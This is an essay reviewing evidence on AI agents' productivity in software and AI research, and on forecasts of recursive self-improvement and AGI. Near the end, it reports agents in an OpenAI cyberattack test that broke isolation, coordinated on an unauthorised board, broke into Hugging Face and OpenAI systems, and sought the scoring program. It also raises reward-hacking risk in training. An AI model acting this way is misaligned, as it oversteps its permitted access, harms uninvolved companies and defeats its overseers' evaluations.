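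The most common objection to tests of agents is that the tasks are unrealistic. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing METR's chart and suggesting, or claiming outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A chart of success on self-contained software tasks can't support that claim by itself.

METR largely agrees with the objection. It writes that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI can automate all jobs, for three reasons. Its human times come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code may finish an eight-hour task much faster. The tasks cover only a few fields. They are also "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's own studies found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially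 when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. For example, a repair can pass every test and still be too badly written for the program's owner to accept.

METR argues that the measure can still reveal a trend. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. METR found roughly exponential growth there too, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. If messy work follows the same pattern, the horizons on METR's chart are too high for it, but the rate of growth is roughly right. This argument is sensible, but it depends on messy work improving as fast as tidy work. Messy work may improve more slowly, because developers can apply reinforcement learning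 most easily where a program can check the result.

One kind of mess is an incomplete instruction. In an analysis of 100 real sessions with coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of users' first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have used the project itself to infer about half of the useful requirements that users added afterwards. In their leading example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The records show that the timed-out payments usually went through, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will charge customers twice.

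One test contains 64 tasks in which a simulated user understands only part of the problem, while the code and records contain evidence of the rest. Eight leading models' rates of full success fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received the partial instruction instead of a complete one. The gap remained even though the models could submit their work up to four times and hear about the consequences. A harness that made the agent plan first didn't close it either. In most failures, the agent could do the work but missed the evidence. For example, it never opened the record that would have settled the question, or it repaired one reported case without looking for the rule behind it.

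The size of the loss is partly due to the test's design. The first instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks and never covers more than two, so these users are vaguer than most. A human contractor would also miss some of what they left out. But the work is the same as when the instructions are complete, so the comparison shows that a model can have the skill a task requires and still fail because nobody told it exactly what the task was. Most tests of agents deliberately remove that difficulty.

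Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in practice, while crediting METR with recognising the gap. Developers' records of their own work offer a rougher check. In October 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's curve for Opus 4.5, a model almost a year older, predicts about 57% success on a three-hour task. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models, the work and the ways of estimating its length all differ, but the lower success rate on real work is consistent with METR's own warnings.

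## What agents have done in real work

METR has also studied programmers who use AI on their own projects, where the tasks were not prepared for a test. Economists have tracked the output of many thousands of developers, and AI companies have published figures on the share of their own research that agents now do. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software and AI research, so it is a poor guide to most other paid work.

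### Trials with experienced programmers

Before agents became common, AI tools for programmers mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials of such a tool with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks, though this estimate was fairly rough, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Less experienced developers gained more.

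In METR's first trial, AI slowed experienced developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for nearly all of them. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20%.

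The tools in that trial are now well over a year old, so the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. But the developers had done the work themselves and were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower, which is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results.

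| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that he thought would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

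The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so METR believes the true speedup is larger than its estimates, but it can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside re-analysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, but this figure depends on assumptions about work that nobody timed, and its author deliberately chose values that favour high speedups.

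The original trial had a milder form of the same problem. A participant explained in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had left out tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large open-ended ones. So the 19% slowdown applies to fairly small, well-defined tasks in code that the developers knew very well. An agent helps less in familiar code because it has to discover things about the project that its user already knows.

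Developers' refusal of $50 an hour to work without AI is evidence that they value the tools, but they might value them for making work less tedious as well as for saving time. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. The two can differ, since someone may use an agent to finish many minor jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR calls surveys a flawed but useful addition to other evidence.

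### A company that set out to double its output

A trial that assigns tasks at random can isolate the effect of AI, but it covers only a few people for a few months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can inspect, and merging it adds the changes to the program.

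By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, or 2.09 times as many. On the company's measure, which counts merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, the figure grew by a factor of 2.31. AI had written about 90% of the pull requests by then, according to the company's labels.

It is harder to tell how much of this increase AI caused. To estimate this, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the changes shared by everyone at the company in the same month.

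| Comparison | Pull requests, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Average active developer, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Same developer before and after AI, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 |
| Same comparison, with company-wide monthly changes removed | 1.46 |

The researchers treat 1.46 as their main estimate. The increase at the moment of adoption was only about 12%, and the rest came as developers gained experience with the tools. However, productive developers also accumulate use faster, so some of the later gain may come from differences between developers rather than from AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods probably underestimate the effect, because most of the developers were using AI by early 2026, and a method that removes everything they had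 in common also removes part of AI's effect.

A developer can meet a target for pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Researchers who studied one company found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, the number of new features per developer roughly doubled, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it likely that the developers produced more code, but they don't show that the code was worth having. The company's spending on one tool, Claude Code, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, more than a tenfold rise per pull request.

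The gain also varied with the age of the code. Developers who adopted AI submitted 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's original trial, which used large, mature projects. The company was unusually favourable to AI in other ways, such as setting no limit on what its developers could spend on the tools, and the researchers regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

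### Why code grows faster than finished software

Pull requests are an intermediate step toward released software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages, from single lines of code to software releases. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. By the time of the study, many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it in private, so the study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

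The table gives estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: tools that complete lines of code, agents that work while the developer watches, and agents that carry out an assigned task alone.

| What the developer produces | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
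| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer told MIT Sloan that he hears of developers doing in minutes what used to take an entire day. Speedups like that can lead to only a modest rise in releases, because writing code is only one part of making software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, check that the changes work together and prepare a version for customers. If those steps take as long as before, they delay the release of much of the extra code.

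Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula. Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while people put the same effort as before into the next stage. The next stage's output is then multiplied by

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on what it receives rather than on the effort people add. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. The researchers' results are consistent with σ = 0.25 (so ρ = −3), which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

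If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. The gain shrinks at each later stage. A tool that helps slightly with the last step before release can therefore increase finished output more than one that greatly speeds up the first step.

The formula is a simplification, since people can move from writing code to checking it, and companies can automate the checking. It summarises the pattern in the data but doesn't prove the cause. Counting releases also treats a version with ten new features the same as a version with one, so some of the missing gain could be in the quality of releases, which the researchers could measure only indirectly.

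They therefore also looked at whether people used the new software. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, sharply in Apple's App Store and Google's Chrome Web Store. Total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra applications may be poor, or they may be good but need more time to attract users. The study can't establish which explanation is right, and it leaves out software that companies sell to one another or write for themselves, like the invoicing program.

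The company with the doubling target shows what happens at one of the later stages. Its pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up mainly by letting AI do the reviewing. Over the study, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests on which human reviewers left a written comment also fell, from 39% to 21%.

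Code quality didn't collapse in the short term. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and soon after merging AI-written code, developers weren't more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures only catch problems that appear within days or weeks. They would miss code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to change next year.

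Human review is also scarce in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular projects, and 61% had no recorded review. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment, so the true share with no human check is probably lower. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments, and an agent reviewing code may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote it, particularly if both run on the same model.

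### AI companies' measures of their own research

The link between agents and AGI is most direct in AI research. AI companies have the best data on what agents do there, but they publish only part of it.

OpenAI based its claim to have an automated "research intern" on usage data. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organisation were running for a combined 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human employee. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those in the top tenth were using more than $7,000. These figures measure how much the agents ran, not what they achieved, so three agents that spend a day on the same failed idea count as three days of work.

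OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure includes any intervention, from a reminder about a file name to the idea that solved the problem. It excludes tasks whose outcome the AI judge couldn't determine.

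This is consistent with the claim about an intern, which OpenAI defines as working under human direction. But an agent whose manager has to step in during most half-day tasks is useful as an assistant and is not yet the researcher planned for 2028.

Some of OpenAI's less formal evidence is more persuasive. Researchers now bring fewer technical problems to colleagues in an internal channel and at regular office hours, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Researchers had no obvious reason to stop asking unless they were getting help elsewhere, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Agents seem to have taken over a real part of the work, although troubleshooting is very different from deciding what to study.

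Anthropic's figures are higher for code than for research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It later published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. They might rate Claude's work generously or misunderstand what people contributed, and no outsider has audited the results.

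Even an accurate 26% would be easy to misread as a measure of speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic, and that the company compared this to Amdahl's law. The law comes from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

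1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

times as fast. Suppose that the work Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time, and that it now takes no time at all. Research would then be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require removing half of all the working time. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the real speedup could be larger, but a rapid rise in the index is compatible with a modest rise in pace.

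Anthropic's own assessment is consistent with this. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August 2026 Risk Report says that AI assistance makes its research significantly faster, but that the company doesn't yet believe the pace has doubled. The pace of research is more informative than the share of code because it covers the research as a whole. It is also much harder to measure, since nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have worked over the same months without Claude.

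METR reviewed an earlier version of this assessment in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It cites its own research on how badly people answer survey questions like the ones Anthropic used, and objects that Anthropic's overall argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A company could therefore overestimate AI's effect on research because its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or underestimate it because its risk assessment pays too little attention to partial automation.

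Outsiders can check a small part of this work by looking at the code that AI developers publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds traces of AI in 17% of their pull requests by the end of the period studied. This is a minimum, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's 80%, which refers to the company's internal code. Pull requests with traces of AI typically had a human review rate about 8 percentage points lower than the others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, with or without traces of AI.

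### Agents with an open research question

A program can check whether a research project's software runs, but not whether the research was worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge that. They gave agents the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote each paper, and had spent months on the same problem, graded the agents' work.

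An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, specialised chips for experiments and full web access to work on each of two questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with any experiments. The agents did better than the researchers' collaborators had expected. Nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

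Both original authors rejected the results, giving the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and even similar to their own early ideas, but the agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed.

The agent working on tables tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With more than four days left, it stopped looking for new approaches and wrote a paper arguing that signals inside the model offered no advantage for the task. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring different methods, but settled on one after five hours.

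Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and most of it was accurate. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to run a different experiment. Each left more than half of its budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of judgement and creative problem solving, though some of the co-authors think the agents simply got stuck on an early conclusion.

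The problem persisted when the researchers repeated the question about tables with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent improved on the earlier work by finding a realistic dataset, but it spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money was gone by the time it had a promising method to test on a larger scale. It too ran experiments that were too small and reported a negative finding.

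Two research questions aren't enough to establish how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Several of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model on this work, and they didn't give human researchers the same six days, which would have shown how much of the failure was due to the deadline. But the graders complained mainly about choices of data and faulty reasoning, and a shortage of time or money can't explain the failure of an agent that stopped with some of both left.

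The result also suggests how developers might train better agents. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise weak research, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, much as they use software tests. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Training this way could also lead to more reward hacking, with agents learning to satisfy the reviewer without doing better research.

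The same research group had a very different result in an earlier experiment with ordinary software. A similar set-up with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app without help. An app needs to work and meet the store's rules, and an agent can check much of that as it goes.

### A huge port and an unplanned attack

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is a much larger example of checkable work. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or system without changing what it does. Agents reportedly ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Reading nearly 49,000 lines a day at one line per second would take more than 13 hours a day, so the engineer is very unlikely to have checked them all. Confidence in the result has to come mostly from automated tests and from how the program performs in use.

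If the figures are right, agents can complete a project on this scale with very little supervision. The figures don't show how many similar projects fail, since people are more likely to publicise a success. A port also suits agents particularly well, because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and anyone can run both and compare the results. The agents didn't have to decide what was worth building, which is similar to the kind of decision that agents got wrong in the research experiments.

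In July 2026, without being asked to, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from one another and from outside systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board they weren't supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

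The agents had also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, after discovering this, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

The agents broke into a real company that had not agreed to take part, which is strong evidence that they can coordinate and keep working toward a goal over many steps outside a controlled setting. They also sought information about their score instead of staying within the task, which is the behaviour that reward hacking experiments give reason to worry about.

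The test is weaker evidence about how often agents behave this way. The 700 agents that joined worked in the same test and could influence one another through shared messages, so they can't be counted as independent cases. The other 500 didn't necessarily refuse, since some may never have had the opportunity to join. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need records from many separate tests, including the uneventful ones that companies have little reason to publish.

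## How agents changed forecasts of general intelligence

Forecasts of AGI used to be based mainly on computing power. In 2020, for example, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and when a developer could afford that much. In the best-known forecasts since 2024, forecasters instead look at the length of tasks that agents can complete, estimate when agents will be able to do AI research, and expect AI to improve much faster after that.

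### From longer tasks to faster progress

The argument begins with the growth of time horizons, the length of the tasks agents can complete. If that growth continues, agents will eventually be able to do everything a software engineer at an AI company does. Once agents write and run all the code, they can take over more of the research, until they also choose the experiments. A company could run many more automated researchers than it could hire human ones, and each generation of models would help build a better one.

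| Step | Premise it depends on | How the premise could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete longer tasks | The trend in tests continues and holds for real work | Untidy work improves more slowly than tasks a program can check |
| Agents automate coding | Long enough tasks cover all of an engineer's job | Some of the job depends on knowledge that agents don't retain |
| Agents automate AI research | Research is mostly engineering, or developers can train judgement too | Agents remain poor at choosing what to try |
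| Progress speeds up | More research effort yields enough new ideas | Ideas get harder to find, or experiments need more chips than companies have |

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball explicitly assumes that AI research consists largely of optimising software, running experiments and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering. Anthropic describes the remaining gap in terms of seniority. A junior employee fixes a broken button, a more experienced one investigates why a network is slow, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next. Forecasters call the scientific version of that last ability "research taste".

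Estimates of the final speed-up differ widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that progress would become 2 to 20 times faster. Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research thinks capabilities could increase a thousand-fold within a year. He points out that perhaps only a few dozen people now produce the biggest innovations in AI, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an equally good system. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts agreed that automating AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway increase in capabilities. But an expert who put the chance at only 5% could also agree with that statement.

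### From the remote worker to "AI 2027"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. He thought chatbots seemed less capable than they were because they had no background on the user's job, answered without thinking for long and couldn't operate a computer. He expected that removing these limitations would produce a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could hire like a new employee. He considered this plausible by 2027, and expected that soon afterwards automated researchers would fit a decade of progress into a year or less.

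In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's conclusion rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Since then, developers have given models computers, much larger context windows and time to reason, roughly as Aschenbrenner predicted. But unlike a new employee, most agents still need a file of notes to remember what they learned the day before.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and several co-authors, turned the argument into a detailed story in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses agents to automate its coding in 2026 and then its research. By the end of 2027, the story reaches misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that doesn't pursue what people intend.

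Eli Lifland, one of the team, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. Readers often took the scenario for the whole team's central forecast, although Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

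### Turning coding speed into a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly revises its forecasts. Its main milestone in early 2026 was the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had raised their estimates of how fast time horizons were growing. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year.

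That change exposes a weakness of the method, since nobody knows what time horizon would be enough. In August the AI Futures Project therefore added a forecast based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. With no help from AI the uplift is 1, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1:

months remaining = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the number of months it takes the uplift's excess over 1 to double. Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

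The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, the smaller of the two speedups in METR's second trial with programmers. With that value, the same formula gives about 44 months, or the spring of 2030. The doubling time is uncertain too. Surveys at Anthropic suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure was the median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a different kind of average. The forecasters allowed for bias and chose a slower rate than the surveys implied.

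The team also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the uncertain inputs for each method and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured their existing views.

### The November revision

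In November 2026 these forecasts moved much further, mainly because of a report by METR, whose researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the rates as about 15 points a year before and 29 after. It also reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions.

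METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October. On that guess, AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this figure of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and concluded that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, an AI so capable that a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI.

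| Method in the November update | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The team's full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Growth in staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

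The methods draw heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so an error in that evidence could affect several of them at once. Anthropic also removed most of the material that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also thought the estimate could be too low for future years if companies automated more of their research.

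When a result surprises a forecaster this much and others can't check it, the surprise may come partly from an error in the result. The team's most dramatic date, February 2027, comes from treating 1.7 as a reliable measurement, although METR's own range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought anyone surprised by METR's findings should have believed the companies' own accounts months earlier.

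### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if a company adds no more people or chips. It requires

r × e × c > 1.

The first term, r, is the return to research, or the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The second, e, measures how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and the third, c, measures how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If their product is exactly 1, each improvement leads to another of the same size. If it is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one.

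Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI and take c to be about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, e must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This matches their published threshold, that one more ECI point must raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports, each point seems to have raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

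With these numbers, the product is about 0.6, so an initial improvement of 10% would lead to a further 6%, then 3.6% and so on, for a total of about 25%. The calculation is compatible with METR's finding that AI is making Anthropic considerably faster. It contradicts only the assumption that a speed-up must keep growing once it begins.

The estimate of 9% is rough. Cunningham and colleagues derived it from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and they found almost no public data on how much computation AI companies devote to automated research. If the true figure is rising, as they believe, it could pass 15% fairly soon. It could also fall if agents run short of something they can't produce themselves, such as chips. Even a million automated researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's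 research computation in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

Faster progress might also be limited to a narrow set of skills, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues include in their analysis. An AI could become excellent at making training more efficient without improving much at law, medicine or management, since companies can test a faster program immediately but have little data on how people do most other jobs. Even a very large gain in the ability to optimise software would not by itself meet a definition of AGI that covers most human work.

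Other economic evidence also points to diminishing returns. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that new ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years, and where persistence works because many easy gains remain. His comparison fits research that a program can check better than it fits decisions about which of several inconclusive experiments to continue for another month.

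### Naam's evidence from company records

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Closing the gap between 9% and 15% would require it to be only about 1.7 times stronger. By both calculations, the loop does not yet sustain itself in 2026, but they have very different implications for 2027.

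In November, Naam compared forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work. He calculated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons projected from the ECI were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

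Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they work more slowly than specialists at an AI company. Naam accepts this but thinks it explains at most a factor of 10.

Even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, agents would close it in a little over two years. Naam's more serious objection is therefore about speed. He reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The data cover only a few months at one company, which also changed its method during that time, but this kind of evidence could show that the argument fails at its first step.

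A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the evidence differently. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that agents' horizons on typical company tasks are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and he sees no sign of the gap growing quickly. But he says he underestimated their horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. He had expected these to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, and they now seem to be about 20 times as long. How agents compare with forecasts therefore depends on the kind of task, so it matters for the argument which kind AI research resembles.

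### How earlier forecasts have done

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The first part came true in software, if completing programming tasks under supervision counts as joining the workforce. The second part is harder to defend for 2025, because METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers early that year, and the company that roughly doubled its pull requests had done so only by April 2026. In Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), Shakeel Hashim observed that the year's biggest advances were in coding agents, which most people never used. Altman wrote only that these changes may happen, so his forecast can't be strictly wrong, but it was early for most companies.

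*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it made specific predictions. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that reality was about a month behind the scenario in September 2025. The scenario's team later judged that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August 2026 it raised that estimate to 70–90%.

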